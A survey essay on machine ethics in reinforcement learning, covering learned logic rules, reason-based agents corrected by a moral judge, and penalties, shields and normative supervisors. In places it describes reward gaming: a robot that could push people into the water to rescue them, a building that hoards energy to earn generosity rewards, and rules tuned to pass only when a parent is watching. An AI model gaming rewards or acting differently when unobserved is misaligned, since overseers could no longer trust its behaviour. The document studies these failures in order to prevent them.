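| 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The result is a rule that anyone can read:

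```
hand_over ← asked, not child_present
```

A real agent has to estimate the pushes from the actions it happens to try, so its path is noisier than this. It would also hand a knife to a child many times while learning, which is a good reason to train it in a simulator.

With a third perception, whether the object is dangerous, the robot needs more than one AND. The program gives each AND its own set of weights and joins them with a soft OR, which can produce this pair:

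```
hand_over ← asked, not dangerous
hand_over ← asked, not child_present
```

The pair is equivalent to the original household rule, which allowed the robot to hand over anything on request unless it was dangerous and a child was present.

Rounding did no harm here because the weights had already reached 0 and 1. Payani and Fekri warn that weights may not get there when a problem is ambiguous, meaning no definite rule fits all the examples. Suppose ten relatives judge whether the robot may hand over a knife with a child in the room, and seven say no. If the program minimises cross-entropy, the error measure Payani and Fekri used for learning from examples, the best fit gives the soft AND a value of 0.3, which means a weight of 0.7 on "no child". To get a definite rule anyway, Payani and Fekri suggest a penalty proportional to m(1 − m), where m is the weight. The penalty is largest at 0.5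 and disappears at 0 and 1. If it is strong enough, the weight goes to 1, and a reader of the finished rule could not tell that three relatives disagreed with it.

### How quickly the possible rules multiply

Each perception can appear in an AND as it stands, appear with "not" in front, or be absent, so n perceptions allow 3ⁿ different ANDs. Three perceptions allow 27, ten allow 59,049, and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. If a rule may join several ANDs with OR, three perceptions allow 256 distinct rules, and ten allow 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits.

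Relations between objects make this worse, because a condition can apply to different pairs of objects. Payani and Fekri give the example of a program that learns what "less than" means from two relations and three variables. These produce 18 possible conditions, which can be combined in 262,144 ways even without negation. Earlier systems reduced this number by restricting the form of a rule. *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) builds on ∂ILP, a method that generates candidate clauses from templates in advance and assigns weights to whole clauses. According to Payani and Fekri, ∂ILP allows at most two conditions per clause, which cuts the 262,144 combinations to 153. This limit would be awkward in ethics. The household robot's exception for a dangerous object, a child and no supervising adult has three conditions, so a learner could only express it by inventing an extra predicate.

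Membership weights make the list of candidates unnecessary. For ten perceptions, an AND needs only 20 weights, one for each perception and one for its negation. But the program still needs experience of enough different situations to find the right values. Ten true-or-false perceptions make 1,024 possible situations. A rule with two conditions applies to 256 of them, while a rule that mentions all ten perceptions applies to only one.

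### An assistant robot in an artificial world

Orten's 2021 master's thesis at the University of Oslo, *Machine Ethics for Autonomous systems*, applied this general kind of rule learning to machine ethics. Orten regards reasoning, continuous learning and above all transparency as critical for an autonomous ethical agent, and wanted a reinforcement learning agent whose policy people could read. The agent is an assistant robot in a synthetic world where each state is a set of true-or-false perceptions. The learner includes a logical reasoning engine, and the robot must infer the correct rule for each action it can take. Orten then made the world harder by adding actions and perceptions.

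In simple worlds the robot inferred fairly basic rules that matched the state of the environment, but in more complex worlds its rules did not generalise much. Orten also found that the method scaled badly in the amount of background knowledge it needed.

In one of Payani and Fekri's tasks, for example, an agent stacks boxes, and they supplied such knowledge by writing definitions that turn the boxes' coordinates into the relation "X is on Y". If an assistant robot needs more and more such definitions as its world grows, its builders will do much of the work that trial and error was supposed to save them, and they will decide a little more of the ethics in advance with each definition they write.

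Orten's result is modest, even though the setting was favourable. The perceptions were already symbols, so the robot had no camera images to interpret, and each action had a correct rule to find. Difficulties that arise in such a world will probably persist in a real kitchen. But a single master's thesis is not enough to show that the approach must fail, and later researchers have made progress on parts of the problem using games and puzzles. None of the experiments described next tested ethics.

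### What later methods can do

Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023) tackle the search problem with a system called NUDGE, described in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*. They first train an ordinary neural network to play a game well. NUDGE then starts from very simple rules, adds one condition at a time, and keeps the rules whose choices best match the network's. It gives weights only to these rules, then adjusts the weights using the reward. In a game about escaping through a door, one rule makes the agent go right if it has no key and the key is to its right.

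In its most selective setting, NUDGE kept 5, 6 and 8 rules for three small games. Agents that used rules generated without the network's guidance had 5, 30 and 40 rules and scored lower in all three. NUDGE also made it easy for people to change an agent's behaviour by editing its rules. In one game, a fish had to eat smaller fish and avoid bigger ones. For a variation in which colour mattered instead of size, Delfosse and colleagues swapped one predicate in the rules and did no further training. The edited agent scored 3.26 on average, against −0.37 for the neural network and −0.64 for random play. The network received no comparable help, so this result doesn't show that rules adapt better by themselves.

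NUDGE keeps its weights in the finished policy, so two agents with identical rules can perform very differently. When Delfosse and colleagues kept the rules but set every weight to 1, the score in Loot, a game about matching keys to chests, fell from 5.66 to 0.51, slightly below the 0.57 of random play. SYMPLEX had a similar problem, since whether the car drove around the pothole depended on the size of the penalties.

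Neural DNF-MT, a system by Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, rounds its weights so that they are no longer needed to read the policy. It uses a different smooth version of AND and OR. Inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, and each unit computes

```
y = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + β),   β = δ(max|wᵢ| − Σ|wᵢ|)
```

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With δ = 1 the unit behaves like AND, and with δ = −1 like OR. Take a weight of 6 on "asked" and −6 on "child present", which makes β = 6 − 12 = −6. If someone asked and no child is present, the total is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6, and the unit's output is almost exactly 1, or true. If a child is present, the total is 6 − 6 − 6 = −6, which means false. Training starts with δ near 0 and gradually strengthens the logic, because the system may learn no rules at all if the logic is strict from the beginning. Afterwards a program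 deletes weights that make no difference and rounds the others to −6, 0 or 6.

Baugh and colleagues compared ordinary networks, their own soft rules, and the rules after rounding. The scores are average returns, and higher is better.

| Test | Ordinary network | Soft rules | Rounded rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-square corridor, position visible | −3.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Four-square corridor, only walls visible | −9.34 | −9.34 | −9.61 |
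| Five-square corridor, only walls visible | −14.30 | −14.21 | −15.36 |
| Blackjack | −0.057 | −0.068 | −0.099 |
| Taxi picking up a passenger | 7.55 | 7.42 | 7.60 |
| Corridor with three doors | −8.00 | −8.00 | −8.00 |

In several of the tests, making the rules readable reduced the agent's performance little or not at all. The rounded policy for the first corridor consists of two short rules, which make the agent go left on the one square where the controls are reversed and right everywhere else. When the agent sees only the walls, it cannot recognise that square, so the best it can do is choose at random. Its rule for a square with no wall on either side is to go left with probability 0.58 and right with probability 0.42.

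The averages do not show all of the damage, however. In blackjack, rounding reduced the share of games won only from 42.2% to 40.8%, but the share of situations in which the agent's preferred move differed from a reference strategy rose from about 20% to 28%. In the taxi test, the average score held up, but in 2 of 10 evaluations the rounded policy failed to finish some journeys within 200 steps. A few bad moves are acceptable in a card game if they hardly change the average, but if the policy contained an ethical constraint, a change in a few rare situations might be important.

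Rounding the weights can change the agent's behavior, as it did in the door corridor. Of 32 training runs, 6 never learned to reach the end within the time limit, and 25 of the remaining 26 produced working rules. In the other run, the rounded rules made the agent turn right and open a door at the same moment. The OR unit for opening doors had three inputs with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In one situation only the input with the weight of 0.76 was true, and the unit's total came to about −1.3, so the agent did not try to open a door. Rounding raised all three weights to 6, which brought the total to 6, and that input alone was then enough to trigger the action. In an ethical policy, rounding could similarly let a minor reason, such as saving the user a little time, decide a matter alone when it should only contribute.

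Rounding also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the result. The blackjack policy depends on only three facts: the player's total, the dealer's visible card and whether the player has a usable ace. Yet one extracted program has 37 ordinary rules and 201 probabilistic ones, some with about 40 conditions. In the door corridor the rules are short, but a neural network supplies their predicates. These have names like `a_5`, and someone has to work out afterwards what they refer to.

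The strongest evidence that learned rules can be corrected comes from the same corridor. Baugh and colleagues changed the task so that the agent had to use the "open" action on the goal instead of walking onto it. They edited a few clauses and converted the rules back into a network, and the agent finished in the fewest possible steps without retraining. An ordinary network trained on the original task could not finish the new one. However, they could not train their system on the taxi task by trial and error, and had to copy the policy from an ordinary network that had already mastered it.

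### Rules that help the agent explore

Veronese, Meli and Farinelli (2025), in *Online inductive learning from answer sets for efficient reinforcement learning exploration*, alternate between reinforcement learning and FastLAS, a conventional ILP system that learns ASP rules without softening the logic. Their agent plays Pac-Man, collecting food while ghosts chase it. After every 100 games, the program takes the few best games so far and turns each move into an example, giving more weight to moves from higher-scoring games. FastLAS then looks for short rules that explain these moves. When the agent next explores, it is more likely to try a move that the rules suggest, but it can still try any other.

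On the larger of two maps, this roughly doubled the average return compared with the same learner without rules, and computing time rose from 4,014 to 5,155 seconds, about 28%. The rules mostly settled down within 70 of the 200 batches of games. FastLAS had 226 candidate rules to choose from, so this was a small search compared with the numbers above. On the larger map the final rules were:

```
move(Dir) ← caps_dist_leq(Dir, Dist, 1)
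move(Dir) ← food_dist_leq(Dir, Dist, 1)
move(Dir) ← not wall(Dir), food_dist_leq(Dir, Dist, 2)
move(Dir) ← ghost_dist_geq(Dir, Dist, 4)
```

The learned rules suggest moving towards a power capsule one square away, towards food one square away, towards food up to two squares away if there is no wall, and in a direction where a ghost is at least four squares away. Veronese and colleagues read the last rule as capturing the need to avoid ghosts, but it does so poorly. Under their definitions, `ghost_dist_geq` holds only if there is a ghost in that direction, so the rule recommends heading towards a distant ghost and doesn't cover directions with no ghosts. The second rule recommends moving towards adjacent food even if a ghost is right behind it. On the smaller map, the final rules don't mention ghosts at all.

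This does little harm in Pac-Man because the rules only steer exploration, and the learned scores determine most of the agent's actions. The agent may still avoid ghosts well. But someone who took the rules as a statement of what the agent will and won't do would be misled. Veronese and colleagues describe them as an approximation of the policy.

More recent work continues in both directions. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses symbolic rules to guide a neural learner, and *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) extracts a logic program from a trained network.

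### Whose ethics does the agent discover?

Suppose all these technical problems were solved and an agent reliably turned its rewards into short, accurate rules. Would it have discovered anything about ethics? In the calculation with the knife, the robot ended up with a rule against handing it over near a child because doing so cost a point. If the robot instead earned a point for handing over the knife when someone asked and a child was present, and lost one for handing it over in any other situation, the same arithmetic would give this:

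```
hand_over ← asked, child_present
```

Nothing in the learning process makes the first rule better than the second. *Chapter 7 Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, from a thesis on agents that learn ethical behaviour, treats the reward function and the expected behaviour as the same thing. The thesis derives the reward from symbolic judgments based on explicitly defined moral values and rules. An agent that learned readable rules from such a reward would mostly recover what someone had already written down, so it would be quicker to read the original. Orten's aim is similar, since the robot is supposed to learn an ethical guideline "embedded in the environment".

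This objection is right about where the moral content comes from, but the agent can still learn something new if designers reward outcomes instead of actions. Suppose the robot loses points only when someone in the simulator gets hurt. It might then learn not to leave a knife on a low table while a child is in the house, even though nobody had thought of that rule. The robot would have discovered a fact about how injuries happen. Kim and colleagues would say that the principle still came from elsewhere, and that observation only helped to apply it. Such facts are still useful, because people who agree that children shouldn't get hurt often overlook ways it can happen. But what the robot learns depends on how accurate the simulator is. If simulated children never climb onto chairs, the robot will treat a high shelf as safe.

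Readable rules can also reveal that a designer chose the wrong reward. Imagine that the designer has no way to measure injuries and deducts points whenever a parent complains. Parents complain only about what they see, so the robot learns this:

```
hand_over ← asked, not child_present
hand_over ← asked, not parent_present
```

A parent who tested the robot would find its behaviour perfect, but anyone who read the second line would immediately see that something was wrong and could probably guess what. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a similar real case, in which the reward was fine but the agent relied on the wrong clue. In the video game Pong, the opponent's paddle constantly follows the ball, so agents can learn to watch the paddle instead of the ball. They play well until the opponent behaves differently. In a readable policy,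 a rule about the opponent's paddle would stand out.

This is the best argument for learning ethical rules by trial and error in a readable form, but it holds only if the vocabulary includes the predicate that reveals the problem. Without `parent_present`, the robot could not express the rule it was following, and might learn one that looked innocent. The reader also has to know already that it is wrong to give a child a knife behind a parent's back, so the moral knowledge comes from the reader.

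A rule can also omit the trade-offs built into the reward function. Suppose a delivery earns 10 points and an injury loses 100. If handing over a knife with a child in the room leads to an injury 5% of the time, the robot gains 5 points on average, and the best rule is `hand_over ← asked`. At 15%, it would lose 5 points on average, and the best rule would include a condition about the child. Someone who reads the shorter rule cannot tell whether the designer forgot about children or set the rewards so that a delivery justified a 5% chance of injury. They would need to check the reward function too.

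## How can an agent learn reasons and priorities from correction?

Suppose a robot hands over a knife on request while a child is in the room. If it only loses a point, it cannot tell whether the request or the child's presence made the action wrong. A person can instead tell it that it should have kept the knife because a child was in the room. Researchers in Saarbrücken, Germany, have designed agents that learn from such corrections. The agent stores the child's presence as a reason for keeping the knife, and it also learns which of two reasons takes priority when it cannot act on both.

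### Reasons that can lose

These agents reason in John Horty's default logic, in which a reason is the condition of a default rule. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis at Saarland University, applies it to a robot that delivers packages across a river with a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the water and drown unless the robot pulls them out. The robot can also push someone off the bridge by driving into them. A theory in Horty's logic consists of facts, default rules and an order of priority among the rules:

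```
facts:   on_bridge, in_water
rule 1:  on_bridge → do_not_push
rule 2:  in_water → rescue
order:   rule 1 < rule 2
```

Here the order puts rule 2 first, but it may also leave a pair of rules unranked.

Suppose someone on the bridge blocks the quickest way to the person in the water. The robot works out that it cannot follow both rules now and adds that to its facts. It must then decide which set of rules to accept. For any candidate set, a rule is triggered if its condition follows from the facts and the set's conclusions. A rule is conflicted if the set's conclusions contradict its own conclusion, and defeated if a triggered rule of higher priority contradicts its conclusion. A set is "proper" if it contains exactly the rules that are triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

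| Candidate set | If the rules are unranked | If rule 2 ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| neither rule | not proper, since both rules belong in it | not proper, since rule 2 belongs in it |
| rule 1 | proper | not proper, since rule 2 defeats rule 1 |
| rule 2 | proper | proper |
| both rules | not proper, since they contradict each other | not proper, for the same reason |

If the rules are unranked, two sets pass the test, and the robot picks one at random so that it can still act.

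If rule 2 ranks higher, it overrides rule 1, but rule 1 stays in the theory and is still triggered. The order matters only while the two rules conflict, so once the person on the bridge steps out of the way, the robot can follow both rules and must do so. Jahn and colleagues count this as an advantage of reasons over rigid rules, since a stronger reason can override a weaker one without eliminating it.

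When a child is present, the exception in the household rule cancels a request for a knife, so the robot has no reason to look for another way to meet it. If the request and the child's safety were instead two ranked reasons, both would still count, and the robot would have to pass the knife to the mother if it could do so out of the child's reach.

### How a correction changes the rules

Baum, Dargasz, Jahn and colleagues first proposed combining this logic with reinforcement learning in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), so that an agent's reasons would generate a shield. Dargasz built and extended the design. Her robot has three neural networks: one for delivering packages, one for rescuing people, and one that predicts which moves would push someone off the bridge. Not pushing people is a constraint, so the robot can keep delivering while a shield blocks the dangerous moves. Rescuing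 is a goal, so the rescue network takes control until nobody is in the water.

The robot starts with no moral rules at all. A moral judge watches it and steps in only when it neglects a duty, naming the duty and the fact that was the reason for it. The robot then does three things:

1. It adds the rule "fact → duty" if it doesn't already have it.
2. It ranks that rule above every rule it was acting on at the time.
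3. It fills in whatever rankings follow. If a is above b and b is above c, then a is above c.

A possible training history looks like this.

| Situation | What the robot does | Correction | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is in the water and the bridge is empty | keeps delivering | in the water, so rescue | adds rule 2 |
| Someone is on the bridge and nobody is in the water | pushes past | on the bridge, so do not push | adds rule 1 |
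| Someone on the bridge blocks the way to someone in the water | happens to pick rule 1 and stays off the bridge | in the water, so rescue | ranks rule 2 above rule 1 |
| The same again | pushes past and rescues | none | nothing |

The robot learns the ranking from a single correction, which is much faster than adjusting thousands of weights. But it has to make the wrong choice first. If it had happened to pick rule 2 in the third situation, the judge would have had nothing to correct, and the robot would have chosen at random again next time.

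The second step can also produce a ranking that nobody intended. Suppose the robot knows only rule 1 and is on the shore, far from the bridge, while one person is on the bridge and another is in the water. It follows rule 1 by pushing nobody but ignores the person in the water, so the judge corrects it. The robot now ranks rescuing above not pushing, although the two duties didn't conflict and the judge didn't mention pushing.

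This does no harm if the judge agrees with the ranking. If the judge thinks that the robot must never push anyone, the next real conflict will bring the opposite correction. The algorithm printed in the thesis adds rankings but never removes them, so each rule would then rank above the other. By Horty's definitions, each would defeat the other, and the only proper set would be the empty one. In every later conflict of this kind, the robot would recognise neither duty and would keep delivering. Further corrections would not help, because the second step would find no rules that the robot had acted on. The software may avoid this by overwriting old rankings. Dargasz's experiments did not test this problem, because the judge always put rescue first.

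### What happened on the bridge

The main test world is a 7-by-7 grid with one bridge. One person walks across the bridge, and another walks along the far shore to a spot where they always fall in. Anyone in the water drowns after 15 time steps, but the robot cannot see the countdown. Dargasz trained the rescue and delivery networks for 3,000 episodes each and the collision predictor on 30,000 random starting positions. The judge, a program with both rules and their ranking written into it, then corrected the robot for 100 episodes.

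For comparison, she trained a second agent on a single reward that combined deliveries, rescues and a penalty for pushing. A method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculates how much weight the moral part of the reward needs so that the best policy always puts it first. Here the required weight was 3.56, although she reports training with 3.45. The table shows the results of 1,000 test episodes in each world.

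| Agent and world | Episodes with someone in the water | Rescues | Pushes | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-based, main world | 631 | 631 | 44 | 1,000 |
| Combined reward, main world | 874 | 874 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Reason-based, 10% chance of drowning per step | 1,000 | 761 | 456 | 1,000 |
| Reason-based, 11% chance | 1,000 | 719 | 458 | 1,000 |
| Reason-based, 30% chance | 1,000 | 413 | 450 | 1,000 |
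| Reason-based, larger world | 577 | 568 | 40 | 1,000 |

In the main world, the reason-based robot did what the judge had taught it. It rescued someone whenever anyone was in the water, and it pushed someone off the bridge only in the 44 episodes where its two duties conflicted.

The combined-reward agent pushed nobody. When someone blocked the bridge, it waited one step for them to move on and still reached the water in time. It rescued more people because it learned where they fall in and waited there, while the reason-based robot often finished its delivery before anyone fell in. Comparing the number of rescues is therefore unfair, but the reason-based robot's 44 pushes are a real difference and were avoidable.

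Dargasz replies that the second agent had overfitted, meaning it had learned quirks of one simulated world, such as how long people stay afloat. The judge doesn't know how long a swimmer has left, and anyone without that knowledge has good reason to hurry. This reply is fair but incomplete, because the conflict also depends on how she defined the duty. She defined it as rescuing people as fast as possible, so in any situation the only move that complies is the one the rescue network picks. Waiting a single step counts as neglect, even if it would harm no one.

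The evidence for overfitting is also incomplete. In the three tests with random drowning, every run started in the dilemma on the bridge, and a collision pushed the person off half the time. The reason-based robot needed no retraining for these tests. But the method behind the combined reward works only when each action has a single possible outcome, so the second agent has no results there to compare. (The thesis is also inconsistent about these tests. Its text says that only the randomness changed, while its appendix lists a larger map.)

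The larger world is a 9-by-9 grid with three bridges and four moving people. The reason-based robot still rescued someone in about 98% of the episodes that called for it, but calculating the moral weight for the other agent had not finished after two hours.

Both agents had trouble when Dargasz moved the place where people fall in. The reason-based robot made only 99 rescues in 396 episodes because its rescue network kept steering it to the old spot. The combined-reward agent made 61 rescues in 791 episodes. Retraining only the rescue network fixed the reason-based robot, while the combined-reward agent needed a new weight and complete retraining.

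In another test, a person who had stood on the left of two bridges during training now stood on the right one. The reason-based robot pushed this person off 438 times in 1,000 episodes without detecting any conflict, because its collision predictor had not learned that people could be there. Retraining the predictor stopped the pushing, but the robot delivered only 586 packages because it kept trying to take the blocked route. Retraining the delivery network as well fixed this, and the rule against pushing stayed the same throughout.

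### Consequences and their probabilities

In the tests with random drowning, the robot rushed to the rescue whether the chance of drowning was 10% or 30% per step. If waiting one step had cleared the bridge, waiting at 10% would have reduced rescues from 761 to about 685 and prevented about 456 pushes. At 30%, it would have reduced rescues by about 124 and prevented about 450 pushes. Whether waiting is better in either case depends on how bad it is to push someone into deadly water. But the robot cannot weigh these outcomes because its rules contain no probabilities.

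Dargasz calls this a major limitation of her approach. She compares it to the objection that strict deontology is fanatical because it forbids breaking a rule even to prevent a catastrophe. The robot also puts every moral duty before its delivery. In one test, a person is stuck in the water but not in danger. The robot could deliver its package on the way by taking a slightly longer route, but it takes the shortest route to the person.

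She suggests several remedies but has not tested them. One is to count a rescue as good enough if its expected success exceeds some threshold. The robot could then wait for the bridge to clear without neglecting its duty. But the threshold would not appear in the rules, so someone who read "rescue as fast as possible" could not tell from it why the robot was waiting.

Horty's logic offers a more open solution, because it also allows reasons for ranking one rule above another:

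```
enough_time      → rule 1 ranks above rule 2
not enough_time  → rule 2 ranks above rule 1
```

Here `enough_time` means that at least one safe move leaves the rescue's expected success above a threshold. (The thesis prints the two rankings the wrong way round for its own notation, but its explanation makes the intention clear.) The threshold is still a moral choice, but it is now part of a rule, where people can find it and argue about it.

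The last remedy is to split the duty to rescue in two and rank the parts separately. Rescuing people before they drown would come first, then not pushing anyone, then rescuing people as fast as possible. If there is time to wait, the robot can fulfil the first two duties by waiting, and it does so because both outrank speed. If there isn't, the first duty outranks the second, so the robot pushes past. This ranking is easy to read and probably closer to what most people think. The original dilemma came partly from combining two duties in one rule. The robot would still have to estimate how long the drowning person has left.

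### A therapist that may not call for help

GRACE, by Jahn and colleagues, applies the same logic to agents of almost any design. The moral module permits types of action, such as reporting a risk. The decision-making module, which contains the original agent, picks a concrete action, such as dialling a number, and the guard checks that action. The three parts are separate so that people can dispute or verify the ethics without examining the whole agent.

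Their imagined AI therapist starts with two rules, of which the second ranks higher:

```
sensitive(X) → protect(X)
wish(X)      → follow(X)
```

A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The message reveals where the patient will be, so the first rule applies. The second rule doesn't apply, because the patient hasn't expressed a wish. The only permitted type of action is protecting the location, and the assistant can't send help without revealing it. The assistant therefore does nothing, and the guard allows this because it doesn't disclose any information.

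The moral judge objects that the harm was foreseeable and that the assistant should have reported it. The moral module adds a third rule and ranks it above the privacy rule, the only one that applied in this case:

```
foreseeable_harm(X) → report(X)
```

The patient then sends a similar message, but this time asks the assistant not to intervene. All three rules apply. Reporting outranks privacy, but nobody has ranked reporting against following the patient's wishes. The moral module therefore classifies both as permissible and leaves the choice to the decision-making module. In this example, that module is a large language model, the part of the system whose reasoning people can't read.

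Jahn and colleagues do this on purpose. The decision-making module can consider things the rules leave out, such as how likely the patient is to go through with it and whether an intervention would succeed. They regard the generality of neural networks as an advantage here. In their story, the assistant decides to call for help because that best fits its goal of providing good therapy, and the guard checks that the assistant is dialling an emergency number.

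This is better than the delivery robot's random choice. But unranked reasons may not be close in strength, and these are unranked only because the question had not come up before. The outcome also depends on the agent's goal. If the company measured success by how long patients keep chatting, the same module might choose to respect the patient's wish, and the moral module could report only that both options were permitted. The judge can add a ranking afterwards, but that doesn't help the first patient. With 20 rules there are 190 pairs to rank, although many will never conflict.

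Jahn and colleagues do not discuss a further consequence of the example. The reporting rule defeats the privacy rule even if the assistant decides not to report, because Horty's definition of defeat requires only that the stronger rule be triggered. The permitted types are then "follow the wish" and "report the harm", and no longer include protecting the location. If the assistant respected the patient's wish but also told the patient's employer about the trip to the park, it would still be following the wish, so the guard would have no grounds to stop it.

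The therapist is a thought experiment. Dargasz has built prototypes of GRACE for reinforcement learning and for language models, but Jahn and colleagues report no measurements and list tests with real human overseers as future work.

### Weights instead of rankings

Numerical weights would close such gaps, since any two numbers can be compared. Jahn and colleagues mention a rival approach, *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024), which uses general-purpose search methods to estimate numerical weights for reasons. There is also a philosophical case for weights. According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026), philosophers almost universally agree that one reason can favour an action more strongly than another does.

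A ranking records which reason is stronger but not by how much, so it cannot add reasons up. Dargasz's robot would push five people off the bridge to reach one swimmer as readily as it would push one. If it used weights instead, with 5 for a rescue and 2 for each push, it would push two people but wait if there were three. A ranking also cannot add up reasons of different kinds. If the therapist's judge ranked reporting above both privacy and the patient's wishes, those two together could never outweigh reporting, even when the rule counted a very small risk as foreseeable.

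*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) starts from a ranking of moral principles and assigns each principle a number that preserves the ranking. For health care, it calls for "archimedean" numbers, meaning that enough small reasons can always outweigh a large one. It also notes that some reasons silence others completely and might need an infinite weight, which would make strict priority the extreme case of weighing.

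On the other hand, rankings are much easier to correct. If a judge says that the robot should have rescued the swimmer, a ranking changes in one definite way. A robot that learns weights finds out only that a rescue weighs more than a push, which is consistent with weights of 5 and 2 but also with 5 and 4. If two people were on the bridge, the robot would push past them under the first pair of weights and wait under the second, and the judge's correction doesn't settle which pair is right.

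Dargasz adds that an agent driven by expected rewards may suddenly behave differently when the chance of drowning rises from 10% to 11%, though nothing of moral importance has changed. Her robot's priorities stay the same at 11% and even at 30%, though she accepts that a morally significant threshold could exist somewhere.

### How much depends on the judge

Dargasz argues that the robot's actions are morally justifiable because good reasons support them. She concedes that nobody can say conclusively which reasons are good without an agreed ethical theory, so the claim depends on the judge. In her experiments, the judge was a program that already contained both rules and their ranking, and the robot learned them. This is good evidence that the update works when the judge's corrections are consistent, but it doesn't show how well the robot would learn from people, whose corrections are sometimes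 inconsistent.

Her judge's ranking is open to dispute. Many philosophers think it is worse to do harm than to allow it. A judge who agreed with them would rank not pushing people above rescuing the swimmer, and if the update worked as intended, the robot would then let the swimmer drown instead of pushing someone aside. The reasons it had learned would support its actions just as well. Dargasz discusses this doctrine and leaves the question open. She suggests involving ethicists in the feedback and starting the robot off with a few reasons that many ethical theories support. These measures would probably rule out the worst judges, but they would not settle whether the robot should push someone aside to save the swimmer.

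A judge's corrections also depend on what the judge knows. A judge who saw that only 413 of 1,000 rescues succeeded might decide that rushing across the bridge was a mistake. Dargasz is wary of showing the judge such figures when they come from an artificial world, since the judge might then overfit too. She thinks they should inform the judge's reasoning if they reflect real conditions. A human judge could also see whether a swimmer was panicking or floating calmly, but the robot could learn from this only if it had a predicate for the difference.

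Finally, the judge teaches the robot its duties but not how to carry them out. The networks learned how from rewards that Dargasz wrote herself. Her judge considered it wrong to drive onto an occupied bridge at all, but the robot had learned only not to hit anyone. The judge kept objecting, and the robot disregarded it because it already had the rule. The judge also expected the robot to rescue people in the order they had fallen in, but the robot went to the nearest person first, who was sometimes someone it had just pushed.

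She did foresee a worse problem, which was that a robot rewarded for each rescue could learn to push people into the water so that it could pull them out. She therefore rewarded it only when the last person had left the water. Corrections from the judge might not have stopped such a habit, because they change only the rules and their ranking, which would already have been right.

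## How do learned rules bind the agent, and how can it slip past them?

An agent can store the right rule and still break it, because its actions come from a policy that may never use the rule. Designers have to connect the rule to the policy, which they can do by penalizing each violation, blocking forbidden actions, or changing how the agent compares its options. With any of these methods, the agent can still obey a rule in a way that defeats the rule's purpose.

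### Why a penalty can be outbid

Alcaraz describes a self-driving taxi whose customer is waiting at the roadside. The taxi is not allowed to stop on the road, because there is a parking spot nearby, and the speed limit is 50 km/h. It can stop anyway, or drive to the parking spot at one of three speeds. The task rewards below are Alcaraz's. Suppose the designer also deducts 50 points per violation, and the company later adds a bonus of 20 points for picking up the customer where they are waiting.

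| Action | Violations | Task reward | After the penalty | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 1 | 100 | 50 | 70 |
| Drive to the parking spot at 30 km/h | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Drive there at 50 km/h | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Drive there at 70 km/h | 1 | 80 | 30 | 30 |

Before the bonus is introduced, the taxi drives at 50 km/h and breaks no rule, but afterwards it stops on the road. A penalty of 1,000 points would outweigh this bonus, but not a bonus of 1,000. If the designer knows the maximum reward for the task, a large enough penalty will always outweigh it, and the method behind Dargasz's combined-reward agent calculates such a penalty. Alcaraz objects that no penalty is safe when the reward has no upper limit.

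Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation doesn't work either. It would erase a loss of 10 points, which gives the agent a reason to commit the violation, and two violations at once would bring no larger penalty than one.

### Judges that turn verdicts into reward

Penalties and rewards work with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm, and readable rules can determine their size. In *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, a chapter of Rémy Chaput's doctoral thesis, programs called judging agents use such rules to compute rewards. The learners manage the energy of buildings on a shared grid, and each judging agent covers one moral value. The one for environmental sustainability, for example, has a rule that buying up to 100 watts from the national network supports the local grid's autonomy, and that buying more defeats it.

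An action has several parts, such as buying, storing and giving away energy, and every judge labels each part moral, immoral or neutral. A judge's score is the fraction of its non-neutral verdicts that are moral, or 0.5 if all its verdicts are neutral. The reward is the average of the judges' scores. In Chaput's example, one judge returns "moral, neutral, neutral", which scores 1, and another returns "immoral, immoral, moral", which scores 1/3, so the reward is 2/3.

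Under this formula, the action in the example earns more than the 1/2 given to an action that both judges consider neutral throughout, even though it drew two immoral verdicts. An agent trained on this reward will accept some wrongdoing for the sake of some good. Chaput notes that many other conversions are possible. Choosing one is a moral decision that doesn't appear in any judge's rules.

Alcaraz worked on another version as an intern. It gives each judge a graph of arguments for and against the action, similar to the graphs that ARIA learns from data. These graphs make some loopholes easy to fix. Suppose a building hoards energy at one step so that it can give it away at the next and be rewarded for generosity. The reward might swing between 0.2 and 0.8, and the active arguments would show the reason, with "stored too much energy" at one step and "gave a lot of energy" at the next. The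 designer can then add an argument, "hoarded at the previous step", which attacks the argument about giving, so that the building is no longer rewarded for this trick.

But someone has to notice the trick first. Alcaraz also considers this kind of reward unsuitable for norms, because the agent can still trade the judges' approval for success at its task.

### Blocking forbidden actions

A shield blocks forbidden actions regardless of the reward they would bring. Safety researchers have programs that compute shields in advance from a model of the environment. Such a shield can also block a harmless-looking move that would make a later violation unavoidable, but its reliability depends on the model's accuracy, as Dargasz's robot showed when its collision predictor failed.

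Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, uses a separate program called a normative supervisor and no learned model of the environment. At every step, the supervisor translates the current situation and the norms into a logic of obligations with exceptions. A theorem prover works out which actions comply, the supervisor removes the others, and the agent takes the remaining action it scores highest.

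The supervisor's norms can be quite general because it reasons from them. In one of Neufeld's versions of Pac-Man, the only obligation is to be benevolent. Under other norms, eating a person counts as not being benevolent, eating a ghost counts as eating a person, and moving south counts as eating a ghost if a frightened ghost is just to the south. The supervisor chains these together and blocks the move. People can also add or remove a norm without retraining the agent.

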